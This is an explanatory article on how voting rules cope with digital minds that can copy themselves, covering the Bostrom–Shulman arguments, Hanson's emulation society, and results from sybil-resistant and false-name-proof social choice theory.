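# Collective decision mechanisms for populations that can copy themselves

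## How copying defeats the counting of votes

A collective decision mechanism is a rule for turning the views of a group's members into one decision. The most familiar one gives each member one vote and adds up the votes. It depends on the fact that nobody can manufacture voters, which has been too obvious to write into constitutions. Parents can add voters by having children, but each child takes about two decades and a lot of money to raise, and many later vote differently from their parents.

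A *digital mind* is a mind that runs on computer hardware, and whether any exists today is an open question. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote the main papers on the politics of such minds at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), they hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and that it is not obvious whether present or near-term AI systems are conscious to any degree. Copying creates a problem for voting only if some digital minds have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. Most of the argument below assumes that they do.

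A *copy* is a separately running duplicate of an existing mind. It starts with that mind's memories and character but may later diverge. A *lineage* is an original and all the copies that descend from it, including copies of copies. A *head count* is any rule that gives a group influence in proportion to its size. One person, one vote is a head count, and so is allocating parliamentary seats by census population.

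As of October 2026, no jurisdiction appears to give AI systems a vote, so for now the question belongs to political theory. The book chapter *Moral Status and Political Membership*, for example, distinguishes a slow and fairly harmonious integration of AI into human life from a fast and radical one, and asks what a rise in the moral status of machines would mean for politics.

### Ada and her ninety-nine copies

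Suppose 100 people vote on a proposal by simple majority. Sixty oppose it and 40 favour it, so it fails. Now suppose that one of the 40, Ada, is a digital mind who can pay for copies of herself, and that her country enrols every mind as a voter from the day it starts running. Ada makes 99 copies, who all agree with her, and the proposal passes by 139 votes to 60.

None of the original hundred has changed their mind, and nobody has cheated. Unlike the votes a fraudster casts under 99 invented names, Ada's 99 votes come from real minds that want the proposal to pass.

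Ninety-nine copies was more than she needed. Twenty would have given a tie at 60 each, and 21 would have won it, 61 to 60. In general, with *S* supporters and *O* opponents, where *O* is at least as large as *S*, a supporter who makes *k* copies wins when *S + k* is greater than *O*. The smallest number that does the job is

*k = O − S + 1*.

Ada has to overcome the margin, and the size of the electorate matters only so far as it makes the margin larger. If a country of 100 million voters splits 60 to 40, she would need 20,000,001 copies to overturn the result. If it splits by a thousand votes, she would need 1,001.

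If each copy costs *c*, winning the vote costs *c*(*O − S + 1*), and a purely self-interested Ada will pay this whenever the proposal is worth more to her. At 1,000 dollars a copy, she needs 21,000 dollars. The cost of each copy is *c = f + rT*, where *f* is the cost of making it, *r* is the daily cost of running it, and *T* is the number of days it has to run until the vote.

A copy can also work, and its earnings offset the cost of creating an extra voter. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider an economy that keeps producing digital minds and hardware until the last mind produced earns just enough to cover its cost. A working copy's vote would then cost its maker roughly nothing, and employers with no political aims would create large blocs of like-minded voters by hiring copies.

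Requiring a larger majority raises the price without removing it. If a proposal needs at least a share *t* of all votes, and the electorate starts with *n* members, Ada's side needs

*k ≥ (tn − S) / (1 − t)*

copies. In her case that comes to 80 copies for a two-thirds rule, 140 for three quarters and 500 for nine tenths. Only unanimity is out of reach at any price, and unanimity lets any single voter stop anything. Higher thresholds also make it cheaper to block. Take a different proposal, one that 80 of the 100 favour. Under simple majority its opponents need 60 copies to force a tie and so defeat it. Under a two-thirds rule they need 21.

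Ada's opponents may of course buy copies too. Suppose her side spends *A* and the other side spends *B*, at the same price. Her side wins if

*A − B > c(O − S)*.

If each copy costs 1,000 dollars, supporters of the proposal have to outspend its opponents by more than 20,000 dollars to win. At ten dollars each, they have to outspend them by just over 200 dollars. As the price approaches zero, so does the right-hand side of the formula, and the views of the original hundred people stop affecting the result. The side with more money wins, and both sides have spent heavily on minds they might otherwise have had no reason to make.

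### How copying differs from having children

Families, sects and nations have always been able to gain votes by having more children, and this never called for new rules. Copying does, because making a copy is faster and cheaper than raising a child, and the maker can better predict how a copy will vote.

Shulman and Bostrom observe that anyone with the hardware can copy software exactly and almost instantly, so population changes that would take humans several centuries could happen in a fraction of one lifetime. A lineage that starts with one mind and doubles 25 times has more than 33 million members, which exceeds the 20,000,001 copies in the national example. A human family that doubled every 25 years would need 625 years to grow that much. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) estimates that an economy of emulated minds might double in size every few weeks. If the lineage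 doubled every three weeks, it would need 75 weeks, which is shorter than most parliamentary terms. Hanson's estimate is speculative, but even if doubling took ten times as long, the lineage would need only about 14 years.

Copying is also likely to be a cheaper way to add voters than raising children. Shulman and Bostrom expect the hardware for a digital mind to become much cheaper than the upkeep of a human brain and body, since a digital mind doesn't need housing, transport or medicine. A copy of an adult is also an adult from the start, so someone who makes one to gain a vote doesn't have to pay for a childhood or wait eighteen years, during which the plan could fail.

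Being able to predict how one's copies will behave matters most in voting. Children's politics resemble their parents' only loosely, but Bostrom and Shulman point out that copying an AI with non-indexical goals produces a population of identically motivated agents, along with large datasets for predicting what they will do. A goal is indexical when it refers to whoever holds it. "The river should be clean" is non-indexical, and a hundred copies of a voter named Ada can share it. If each copy instead thinks "I should own the mill", which is indexical, they are rivals. Copying herself to win a vote therefore assumes that Ada backs the proposal for a reason her copies can share. Many political causes meet this condition. A proposal to enrich Ada personally might not, unless she first settled how she and her copies would divide the proceeds.

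A maker who can foresee how her copies will vote can also get around the secret ballot, the usual defence against vote buying. The secret ballot works because a buyer cannot check how the people he paid voted, but Ada does not need to check. Her copies vote for the proposal out of their own conviction, so a law against bribery does not apply.

The maker doesn't have to hold the view herself, either. A company with no opinion on the river could pay a sincere believer to copy herself, or could design new minds from scratch to want what its client wants. These minds are not strictly copies of anybody, although each may have thousands of copies a day later.

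### Shulman and Bostrom's argument

In their two papers, Shulman and Bostrom use these facts to argue against leaving democratic rules as they are. Their argument is roughly as follows.

1. Some digital minds could have the same moral status as human beings. Two principles support this. If two beings have the same functions and the same conscious experience, then a difference in what they run on makes no difference to their moral status, and neither does a difference in how they came into existence.
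2. Democratic principles give beings of equal status an equal say.
3. Digital minds can multiply until they run short of hardware, and so could come to outnumber humans enormously.
4. Equal say would then hand political control to the most prolific digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom mention in particular control over transfer payments and over the system of property rights.
5. Makers may be able to mass-produce minds that reliably support a given cause. Where they can, control passes to whoever pays for the production.

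From this the 2023 paper concludes that "we must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate such creation".

The claim applies only once somebody can mass-produce reliable supporters. A world with a few thousand expensive digital minds that often disagreed could carry on voting as before. Bostrom and Shulman also make a broader point that doesn't depend on anyone scheming to buy supporters. If nobody regulates reproduction, the values of existing electorates give way to those of whatever reproduces fastest in the very short run. A lineage that likes making copies of itself ends up governing, even if it never set out to.

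One response is to reject the first step and deny that digital minds matter morally. This solves the problem if the denial is true, but if it is false, a vast population is left without a voice. Another response is to accept the outcome. If 139 beings with real interests want the proposal and 60 do not, perhaps it ought to pass, and somebody who cares only about total welfare may find little wrong with that. But the fifth step is a problem even for people who are willing to lose to a majority. They accept defeat because the count is evidence of what the members of their society want, and Ada's majority is mostly evidence of how many copies Ada could afford.

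The second step, that each copy is a new person, is less secure than it looks. Shulman and Bostrom allow in a footnote that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original. If Ada and her copies are one person running in a hundred places, "one person, one vote" already gives them a single vote between them. But this is hard to rely on, because copies diverge. A copy that has lived in another city for ten years has a much stronger claim to be a different person than it had on its first day, and electoral law would have to set a date on which it became one. Bostrom and Shulman also hold that two runs of the same program involve twice as much conscious experience as one. So even if a hundred Adas count as one voter, a bad law may cause them a hundred times as much suffering as it would cause one Ada.

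Copying creates a similar problem for welfare payments. If a state pays everyone a basic income from taxes, and digital minds have as good a claim to it as humans, a fast-growing population would soon exhaust the budget. An equal payment would then have to fall below what a human can live on, towards what a digital mind can live on. The same problem affects voting and anything else guaranteed to each person, when anyone can enlarge the population.

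Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a state can tell a fair adjustment from prejudice against machines by asking whether we would endorse the same measure for non-digital minds in the same circumstances. They imagine that humans could put garden waste into a biochemical reactor and get a baby every few minutes. Societies would surely restrict the practice, for instance with bonds or quotas, because otherwise a few enthusiasts would bankrupt every welfare system. They then imagine that humans could make any number of exact duplicates of themselves. In that case they expect constitutional changes to keep elections from depending on who could afford the most "voting-clones", and they suggest that a maker might have to share her vote with her duplicates. They argue that if we would accept such rules for ourselves, it may be acceptable to apply similar rules to digital minds with similar powers.

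The test answers one objection fairly well. Someone who would refuse a human millionaire 99 extra votes for 99 duplicates can refuse Ada the same votes for reasons unrelated to her being software. The test is less useful for choosing among the possible adjustments, since several would pass it.

Splitting a human's vote among a hundred duplicates also raises a problem of fairness, because the duplicates would be people. Each would remember a lifetime as a full citizen but hold only a hundredth of a vote. The complaint is weaker if each also remembers deciding to be copied, but a copy that a thief or an employer made without the original's consent would have no such memory. Bostrom and Shulman count involuntary copying among the abuses that digital minds would need protection from. They nevertheless think a state might limit the political power of copies that come from illegal mass replication,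 even where those copies have the same moral status as everyone else, to remove the incentive to make them. In an earlier paper, they warn that people have used arguments for the special privilege of one group to justify a great deal of oppression, and they ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy.

### Democracy among emulations

Much of the early discussion concerned one kind of digital mind, the whole brain emulation, or "em" in Hanson's term, which is a computer model that reproduces the signalling of a particular human brain. *Ideas wanted*, a post on the web forum LessWrong connected with a project at the Future of Humanity Institute, asked what would happen to democracy in a society of ems. It listed virtues that people claim for democracy, such as legitimacy, stability and the competition of ideas, and asked readers which of them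 could survive copying and which should.

To preserve voting by head count, one reader suggested that new copies should wait for their votes until they had diverged from the original. Another noted that children already face a similar delay, since parents may teach them what they like but must wait 18 years for them to vote. One objection was that ems could be built not to diverge, and the lineages that stayed uniform would win more elections and spread. A defender of the delay replied that it would at least stop people from multiplying just before an election and merging again afterwards. Both were right. In the price formula, a waiting period lengthens *T*, which hurts a buyer who has to pay for idle copies but hardly affects one whose copies earn enough to support themselves.

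One proposal was for the state to require real differences between maker and copy. A reader objected that a government that decides how copies must differ, with the aim of making them vote differently, might as well set the policy itself. Another proposal was for maker and copy to split the maker's vote. The most unusual proposal would replace votes with a composite representative, to which every mind would contribute some of its memories. Duplicate memories would be merged, so a lineage of a thousand near-identical members would add little more than one member could. Nobody has the technology for this, but the proposal addresses the problem with Ada's majority, because her copies add to the count but contribute hardly any new experience.

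Other readers doubted that a head count was worth saving. One argued that giving every running instance a vote would force the state to restrict copying severely, which would create either a large class of unlicensed copies without rights or an illegal underworld that the government put down by force. Another compared this to one ethnic group outbreeding its neighbours a thousand times faster than usual, and noted that people already kill each other over such changes at the usual speed.

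Hanson's book covers politics as one part of a long forecast of em society, and he mostly tries to predict what ems would do. In the chapter on politics, he concludes that one em, one vote works badly because ems run at different speeds. He takes the cost of running an em to be proportional to its speed, probably from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. The money that runs one em at human speed could therefore run a thousand ems at a thousandth of that speed, and a head count would give those slow ems a thousand votes. The cheapest way to buy an election would be to run large numbers of very slow ems.

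Hanson considers it feasible to weight votes in proportion to speed, though this would require intrusive monitoring of how fast each mind runs. Speed weights remove the gain from creating slow voters, because a thousand ems at a thousandth of human speed together carry the same weight as one em at human speed. They don't remove the advantage of Ada's budget, because if speed costs money, a voter with more money can buy more weight. A reader of *Ideas wanted* made this point when someone asked whether an em at ten times human speed, for whom a four-year term lasts 40 years, should have ten times the vote. The reader replied that if ems can turn money into speed, this roughly means more power for the rich.

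Hanson expects lineages, which he calls clans, to become the main units of political life. He forecasts that most wages will go to the thousand or so most productive clans, whose members will trust one another more than human relatives do. Shifting coalitions of clans may dominate the politics of cities and firms, using up a lot of resources through lobbying and constant changes in policy, and ems may try many policies to limit these coalitions. If this is roughly right, reformers who settle how many votes Ada's lineage gets will still have to account for how easily its members can act together.

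### Four families of alternatives

The alternatives to a plain head count fall into four families. Sortition chooses decision-makers from the population by lot. Quadratic voting gives each voter a fixed number of credits and requires *v*² credits to cast *v* votes on a question, so each additional vote takes more credits than the last. Weighted voting weights each being's vote by how much the decision matters to it. Fixed representation gives each lineage or constituency a set share of votes or seats, regardless of its size.

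The constituencies in that last family need not be geographic. *Reimagining Democracy* (2025) points out that districts follow geography because no other arrangement made sense two centuries ago, and a country could just as well group its voters by age or even by birthday. The remaining option, the other half of Bostrom and Shulman's choice, is to keep one vote per person and limit copying by law.

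## What it means for a voting rule to resist copying

Ada won her vote by making copies of herself. Some alternatives to a plain head count would make that impossible, and others would only make it harder. A country choosing among them needs to know which kind it is choosing.

### Three grades of resistance

Let *p(k)* be the probability that Ada's side wins after she makes *k* copies who all vote as she does, with the ballots of everyone outside her lineage held fixed. A rule is *copy-resistant* if *p(k)* is at most *p(0)* for every *k*, whichever side Ada takes and however the others vote. Under such a rule, she has no electoral reason to copy herself, even if copies are free.

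A weaker grade of resistance lets copies add influence, but less than in proportion to their number. Suppose the state gives a lineage of *m* members a combined weight of *w(m)* votes. A plain head count sets *w(m) = m*, and a copy-resistant rule could keep *w(m)* at 1. Under rules between these two, *w(m)* rises as the lineage grows, but the weight per member, *w(m)/m*, falls. If the weight were the square root of the membership, Ada's lineage of 100 would have 10 votes and her side would lose by 49 to 60. She would need 441 copies to win, compared with 21 under simple majority. At 1,000 dollars a copy, her cost would rise from 21,000 to 441,000 dollars. At ten dollars a copy, the 441 copies would cost 4,410 dollars, which many people could afford, so diminishing returns protect a vote only while copies remain fairly expensive.

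In the weakest grade of resistance, influence grows in proportion to the number of copies, but copying costs more than the added influence is worth. Suppose winning is worth *V* to Ada, each copy costs *c*, and *p(k)* is her probability of winning after making *k* copies. She has no reason to copy herself if *V*[*p(k) − p(0)*] is less than *ck* for every *k* ≥ 1. Majority voting among humans already has this kind of resistance.

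A small cost per identity is often not enough to deter copying. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) gives the example of a prize worth 10 that participants share in proportion to the number of identities each has registered. Each identity costs 0.1, and the other participants have three between them. A player with one identity expects to gain 2.4, and a player with two expects 3.8. If we extend the calculation, the player does best with 14 identities, for a gain of about 6.8. Each identity would have to cost at least 1.5, fifteen times as much, to remove the incentive to register more than one.

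### Sybils and real copies

Most formal work on extra votes concerns *sybils*, false identities with no separate person behind them. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna credit John Douceur with first identifying the sybil attack, in which one party uses many such identities to sway a system. The usual setting is a website whose operator cannot tell whether two accounts belong to different people. Discarding a sybil's vote disenfranchises nobody, because the person behind it has already voted. But a copy may have interests of her own, so a state that discards her vote may be disenfranchising someone.

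Some results about sybils nevertheless hold for copies. A copy's ballot looks exactly like a sybil's, so theorems about the effect of adding identical ballots cover both. Other theorems rate a rule by how well it protects "honest" voters, and these apply to copies only once someone has decided whether copies count as honest. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) defines sybils as fake or duplicate voters, which is reasonable when the duplicate is an account but much harder to defend when it is a person.

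Unlike the website, a state could also keep a register of lineages and give each lineage one vote. Ada's copies would then add no votes to her side, but an unrelated newcomer who agreed with her would add one. This rule is copy-resistant but not *false-name-proof*, which formally requires that nobody gain by voting under additional identities. It fails because the formal definition assumes that the rule cannot tell an additional identity from a newcomer. The impossibility results below therefore apply only to a state that cannot or will not distinguish copies from strangers.

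Another criterion for voting rules, the economist Nicolaus Tideman's independence of clones, has a confusingly similar name but concerns candidates. It requires that the result stay the same if a party runs two nearly identical candidates instead of one. Plurality voting fails this requirement because the two may split their supporters and both lose. A rule can meet Tideman's criterion and still reward anyone who duplicates voters.

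### Why majority rule rewards copying

No anonymous rule under which majorities prevail can be copy-resistant. A rule is *anonymous* if its result depends only on the ballots, not on who cast them.

1. Take a proposal with *S* supporters and *O* opponents, where *S* is at least 1 and smaller than *O*. Opponents are the majority, so the proposal fails.
2. One supporter makes *O − S + 1* copies, who all vote as she does. The ballot box now holds *O + 1* votes in favour and *O* against.
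3. These are the same ballots that *O + 1* unrelated supporters and *O* opponents would have cast. In that electorate the proposal has a majority and passes.
4. By anonymity, the same ballots give the same result, so the proposal passes here too. Copying has changed the outcome.

In Ada's vote, 22 Adas and 39 other supporters cast the same 61 ballots as 61 strangers would. To stop her, a voting rule must either consider who cast each ballot, which gives up anonymity, or let the side with a majority of ballots lose.

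Both are serious losses. Anonymity, among other things, prevents a government from discounting the ballots of people it dislikes. Meir and colleagues take a 1952 theorem by Kenneth May to show that majority rule is the only natural rule for a choice between two options. May proved that majority rule is the only one that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single changed vote break a tie.

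### Rules that disregard duplicate ballots

In *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) show that even if a country gives up majority rule, few anonymous, deterministic voting rules meet two requirements. The first is false-name-proofness, which means that no voter ever gets a result she prefers by casting her own ballot again under other identities. The more common definition, which they call *strong* false-name-proofness, also covers extra ballots that differ from her own. The second is *participation*, which means that no voter ever does better by staying at home.

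Together, the two requirements mean that a duplicate ballot cannot change the result. If a second Ada arrives and votes as the first did, false-name-proofness implies that the first Ada cannot prefer the new result to the old one, and participation implies that the second cannot prefer the old result to the new one. They have the same preferences, and the model assumes that voters are never indifferent between two options, so the two results must be the same.

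If a voting rule resists copying, discarding every repeated ballot does not change the result. In a yes-or-no vote, that leaves at most one ballot on each side, so the rule must give the same result at 40 to 60, 139 to 60, 99 to 1 and 1 to 99. If unanimous electorates are to get their way, the rule must either always pass the proposal when voters are divided or always reject it.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that these two requirements imply anonymity and exclude *neutrality*, which demands that the rule treat the options alike. For example, if a yes-or-no vote has one supporter and one opponent, a neutral rule must reverse its result when the names of the two options are swapped. But the swap still leaves one yes and one no, so an anonymous rule must give the same result as before.

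*False-name-proof and strategy-proof voting rules under separable preferences* (Fioravanti and Massó, 2024) proves a similar result for votes on a list of items, any number of which may pass. It assumes *separable* preferences, meaning that a voter who likes an item wants it added whatever else passes. It also requires that every combination of items be a possible result and that no voter gain by misreporting their preferences. Under these assumptions, a rule is false-name-proof only if each item needs either one vote or all the votes to pass.

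Any threshold between one vote and unanimity gives somebody a reason to add votes. Suppose an item needs *q* votes out of *n* to pass, where 1 < *q* < *n*. If the threshold for *n* + 1 voters is *q* or lower, a supporter whose side has *q* − 1 votes can win by duplicating herself. If it is higher than *q*, an opponent who faces exactly *q* supporters can defeat the item by duplicating himself.

Under the one-vote rule, Ada's proposal passes before she makes any copies, as would any other proposal with even one supporter. Under the all-votes rule, it fails however many copies she makes, and so does a proposal with 99 supporters and one opponent. Fioravanti and Massó themselves call such rules unappealing, especially for large electorates, where unanimity is rare.

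Decisions about an amount are also vulnerable to copying. The usual method is to take the median of what voters ask for, but a voter who wants an unusually low figure can drag the median down by voting several times. Fioravanti and Massó describe a 2011 result by Todo and colleagues that identifies which rules avoid this weakness, among those that are anonymous and never choose an outcome when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. If a country used one of these rules to set its river-cleaning budget, it would fix a default in advance, say 10 million dollars. If every voter wanted more, the budget would rise to the smallest figure anyone had asked for. If some wanted more and others less, it would stay at 10 million, however many voters were on each side.

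Separable preferences are a strong assumption, since a voter may want a dam or a bridge but not both. If voters may hold any preferences over combinations, Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that no rule can satisfy false-name-proofness and participation while also allowing every combination as an outcome, depending only on each voter's favourite combination, and treating all items alike. They also show that adding even one non-separable preference makes some of the rules that work for separable preferences fail.

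One of the rules in their proof is less extreme than one vote or all votes. Each voter names a favourite package of items, repeated packages count once, and an item passes if it appears in more than half of the *distinct* packages. A hundred identical Adas then count as one, but Ada can get round this rule by having her copies vote differently. Suppose that some voters want only a new school, some only a tram, some nothing at all, and Ada's side only a clean river. The river appears in one package out of four and fails. Ada then adds three copies, who vote for the river and the school, the river and the tram, and all three. The river now appears in four packages out of seven and passes, while the school and the tram appear in three each and fail. Three copies are enough even if millions of people vote for the other packages. The rule is therefore false-name-proof but not strongly false-name-proof.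 The strong version matters more for copying, because a maker can instruct her copies or design minds that want slightly different things.

### Unanimity or a coin

Neutrality becomes possible again if the rule can use chance. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, considers anonymous rules that may use a lottery, and calls one *anonymity-proof* if it satisfies participation and is strongly false-name-proof. He identifies every neutral rule of this kind. Each such rule has a fixed probability, which may be zero, of picking an option at random regardless of the votes. Otherwise it draws two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one, that option wins, and if they disagree, a fair coin decides.

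For a yes-or-no vote, the best rule in this class adopts the unanimous choice if there is one and otherwise decides by a fair coin toss. Ada's proposal has a 50% chance of passing at 40 votes to 60 and at 139 to 60, so her copies don't help her. It would also have a 50% chance at 99 to 1. Lotteries that depend more on vote counts, such as the random ballot, fail Conitzer's test because each extra ballot improves the odds of whoever casts it.

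The rule does even worse with three options. Suppose every voter prefers a park to a car park, but they disagree about how each compares with a market. One time in three, the draw pairs the park with the car park, and the park wins. Otherwise, the draw pairs the market with one of the other two, and a coin decides the winner. The park therefore wins half the time, the market a third and the car park a sixth, even though every voter prefers the park to the car park.

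The coin rule resists copying, but anyone who can create minds can still exploit it. If all 100 voters oppose a proposal, it is certain to fail. If a company then designs and enrols one mind that sincerely supports it, the proposal's chance of passing rises to 50%. Conitzer's theorem doesn't rule this out because it concerns voters who cast extra ballots, and here every voter casts only one.

### When extra votes cost money

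Conitzer's result assumes that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, assume instead that each voter casts one vote for free and pays *c* for every further one, with *c* measured as a fraction of what winning is worth to that voter. False-name-proofness then requires only that no extra vote raise its caster's chance of winning by more than *c*. The most responsive neutral rule that also satisfies participation uses up this whole allowance. If each side has at least one vote, the leading side wins with probability

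*min{1, ½ + c × margin}*,

and a side with all the votes wins outright.

Suppose that winning is worth 50,000 dollars to every voter and that a copy costs 1,000 dollars, so *c* is 0.02. If the vote is 60 to 40 against Ada's proposal, it passes with probability 0.1. Each copy she adds raises that probability by two percentage points, which is worth 1,000 dollars to her, the same as the copy costs. She could guarantee a win with 45 copies, but they would cost 45,000 dollars, as much as the increase in her chances is worth. Under simple majority, she could guarantee a win for 21,000 dollars.

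The rule works better in large electorates. It chooses partly at random only when the margin is below 1/(2*c*), which is 25 votes here, and a result that close is very unlikely in a country of millions. Wagman and Conitzer prove that the probability of choosing the majority's option approaches 1 as the electorate grows. Their later article, *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives* (2014), extends the approach to arbitrary costs.

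This protection largely disappears when voters can share the cost of extra votes. In Wagman and Conitzer's example, *c* is 0.15 and two voters face two others. If the two on one side agree to cast one extra vote each, their chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so each gains 0.3 at a cost of 0.15. A rule that also deters groups has to respond much more weakly to votes. Their best such rule would give Ada's proposal a 49.2% chance with 40 votes for and 60 against, and a larger electorate no longer makes the outcome reliable. If *c* is 0.1 and each voter favours a given option with a probability between one third and two thirds, the rule picks the minority's option at least 40% of the time in very large electorates.

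Real copies weaken the deterrent further, because a copy of a committed Ada cares about the result as much as Ada does, whereas a sybil gains nothing from it. A hundred Adas may have up to a hundred times as much to gain as one, and they can probably agree to share costs more easily than a hundred strangers. If copies earn enough to support themselves, *c* falls towards zero and both of Wagman and Conitzer's rules reduce to the coin.

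### Favouring the status quo

Another group of researchers accepts that extra votes will have some influence and tries to limit the damage. Their approach began with a general criticism of voting theory in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*. Shapiro and Talmon (2019) argue there that a No vote on a single proposal is a vote for the status quo, and that voters should keep this option when they face several proposals. If a government offers three new sites for a hospital, people should also be able to vote for leaving it where it is. Otherwise, whoever draws up the list can rule out the status quo without asking anyone.

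Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, used the status quo as a defence against sybils. They require a voting rule to have both *safety*, meaning that sybils cannot change the status quo against the will of the majority of honest voters, and *liveness*, meaning that the honest voters can change it against the will of the sybils. Their rule requires a simple majority plus half the sybils' share of the electorate, so with 20% sybils a proposal needs more than 60% of the vote.

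To see where this figure comes from, let σ be the sybils' share of all votes and *t* the share needed to pass, and suppose that everybody votes. Safety is hardest to achieve when every sybil votes for change. A proposal that passes then has more than *t* − σ from honest voters, and this has to amount to at least half of the honest share, which is (1 − σ)/2. So

*t ≥ (1 + σ)/2*.

Liveness is hardest when every sybil votes against change. Even if the honest voters are unanimous they have only 1 − σ, so

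*t < 1 − σ*.

Some value of *t* meets both conditions only if (1 + σ)/2 is less than 1 − σ, which means σ must be less than one third.

No other rule can do better, because two cases that require opposite outcomes can produce identical ballots. Suppose that exactly one third of the voters are sybils and that two thirds of the votes are for change and one third against. If all the honest voters want change and all the sybils oppose it, liveness requires the proposal to pass. If the sybils want change and the honest voters are evenly split, the proposal has no honest majority, so safety requires it to fail.

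Meir and colleagues extend the analysis to honest voters who abstain. If these voters make up a share μ of the whole population, safety and liveness are compatible only if 3σ + 2μ < 1. With 20% abstaining, sybils must make up less than 20% of the population. If the abstainers are a random sample of honest voters, the condition loosens to 3σ + μ < 1, which allows just under 27%. Low turnout quickly makes it impossible to guarantee both safety and liveness. Meir and colleagues mention a participatory budgeting vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which 7.5% of eligible voters took part. At that turnout, the stricter condition fails even without sybils.

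A simpler form of the rule adds virtual votes for the status quo. With full turnout, the number of virtual votes needed for safety equals the number of sybils. If the state treats Ada's copies as sybils and knows how many there are, it adds one virtual vote for each copy. Her 99 copies bring the proposal to 139 votes, but the status quo has 159, of which 60 are real and 99 virtual, so the proposal fails. Here is how she fares under this rule and the others.

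| Rule | 40 to 60, no copies | 89 to 60, with 49 copies | 139 to 60, with 99 copies | 99 to 1, no copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| One vote is enough | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Every vote is needed | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Unanimity or a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Costly extra votes, *c* = 0.02 | 10% | passes | passes | passes |
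| One virtual vote per copy | fails | fails | fails | passes |

The last row looks better than the others partly because Ada wants something changed. Her 99 copies make up 49.7% of the population of 199, well above one third, so liveness fails. If she used them to defend the status quo, the original hundred could vote unanimously for change and still lose. If she had only 49 copies, 32.9% of a population of 149, a unanimous hundred would win 100 to 98. If two of them abstained, the vote would be tied and the status quo would stand.

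Liveness guarantees no more than that, and a minority can still use copies to block a proposal that most people favour. In the earlier example, where 80 of the 100 favour the proposal, its opponents need 60 copies to block it under simple majority. They need only 30 when each copy also adds a virtual vote to their side. Those 30 copies make up 23% of the resulting population, which is within the one-third limit.

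Meir and colleagues say the impossibility results do not apply in their model. The rule avoids them by treating the two options differently and by letting extra votes matter as long as they cannot push through a change that the honest majority rejects. It is not copy-resistant by the definition at the start of this section, because a defender of the status quo still gains by copying herself.

### When the extra voters are real

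If Ada's copies are people, safety instead means protecting a majority of the original hundred from a majority of everyone alive, so 60 people prevail over 139. Defending that requires a reason why the originals should decide, for instance that Ada should not benefit from having enlarged the electorate. The mathematics doesn't provide such a reason, and neither does Shapiro and Talmon's case for always listing the status quo, which justifies offering the option but not giving it extra votes.

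The bias towards the status quo also hurts copies with a grievance the most. New kinds of minds are likely to start with few legal protections, so they will mostly need the law to change. Suppose the copies propose a law against deleting a copy without her consent. The rule matches every vote they cast for it with a virtual vote against it, so their votes can't help it pass, although they could help block a law they opposed. The proposal passes only if more than half of the originals support it.

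Managers of online communities try to keep the share of sybils low by detecting and removing them. Removing real copies would mean disenfranchising people or worse, so a state would instead have to limit how many copies anyone may create.

The line between the two groups can also move. Suppose that after some years 50 of Ada's 99 copies have diverged so far that the state accepts them as voters in their own right. The honest electorate is then 150, and the remaining 49 copies are 24.6% of the total, which is back under the one-third limit even though the population hasn't changed. The formulas take σ as given. A community can estimate it for sybils by investigating a sample of accounts, but with copies, the state may know exactly how many there are and still have to decide how many to count as separate voters.

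## What political equality requires when minds can be copied

How many of Ada's copies a state should count depends on what it owes people as equals. Here are three claims about that, each easy to accept on first hearing:

1. A copy of a person is another person, with the same standing as the original.
2. People of equal standing have a right to equal votes.
3. Nobody should be able to win a vote by making the most copies.

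Once copying is cheap, these claims conflict. If Ada's 99 copies are people of equal standing, they have a right to 99 votes, and her proposal passes by 139 to 60 because she could afford to make the copies.

The conflict arises only if the state lets Ada copy herself and larger numbers help a side win. Under the unanimity-or-coin rule, for instance, every copy casts an equal ballot and Ada gains nothing by copying herself, but 99 people can lose to one on a coin toss. A country that allows copying and gives larger groups an advantage has to give up at least one of the three claims.

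### The case for each claim

The case for the equal standing of copies rests mainly on two principles from Bostrom and Shulman. *Substrate non-discrimination* rules out differences in moral status based on what a mind runs on, so Ada has the same status as her human neighbours. *Ontogeny non-discrimination* rules out differences based on how a mind came to exist, so Ada's copies have the same status as she does.

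Bostrom and Shulman note two possible exceptions. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren holds that relationships can raise a being's status, so that a baby or a pet has a higher status than its capacities alone would give it. Shelly Kagan holds that a severely cognitively disabled human has a higher status than an animal with similar faculties, because the process that produced the human could easily have produced someone with typical faculties. Neither exception seems to count against Ada's copies. They have all of her capacities, so they don't need a relationship to raise their status, and copying Ada reliably produces someone like her.

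In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) defend equal standing without relying on consciousness. They start from John Rawls's view that a person is someone with two moral powers. One is the ability to understand what justice requires and act on it, and the other is the ability to form and revise a conception of the good, meaning a view of what makes a life worth living. They argue that an AI system could have both without feeling anything, though they don't think any current system does. A copy would presumably inherit its original's powers. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also hold that these powers belong to a being that persists, and they doubt that something running for only a few minutes could be a person. That might exclude a copy that Ada runs for one afternoon to cast a ballot, though it would not exclude a copy that keeps running.

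The simplest argument for the second claim, that equal standing brings equal votes, is to imagine the alternative. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *New in Draft: Strange Intelligence*, describes an AI person named Shriya who duplicates herself, and observes that a duplicate without citizenship or a vote is not fully Shriya's equal. He also imagines a wealthy AI who makes a million duplicates just in time to register for an election, so he sees the appeal of the third claim too.

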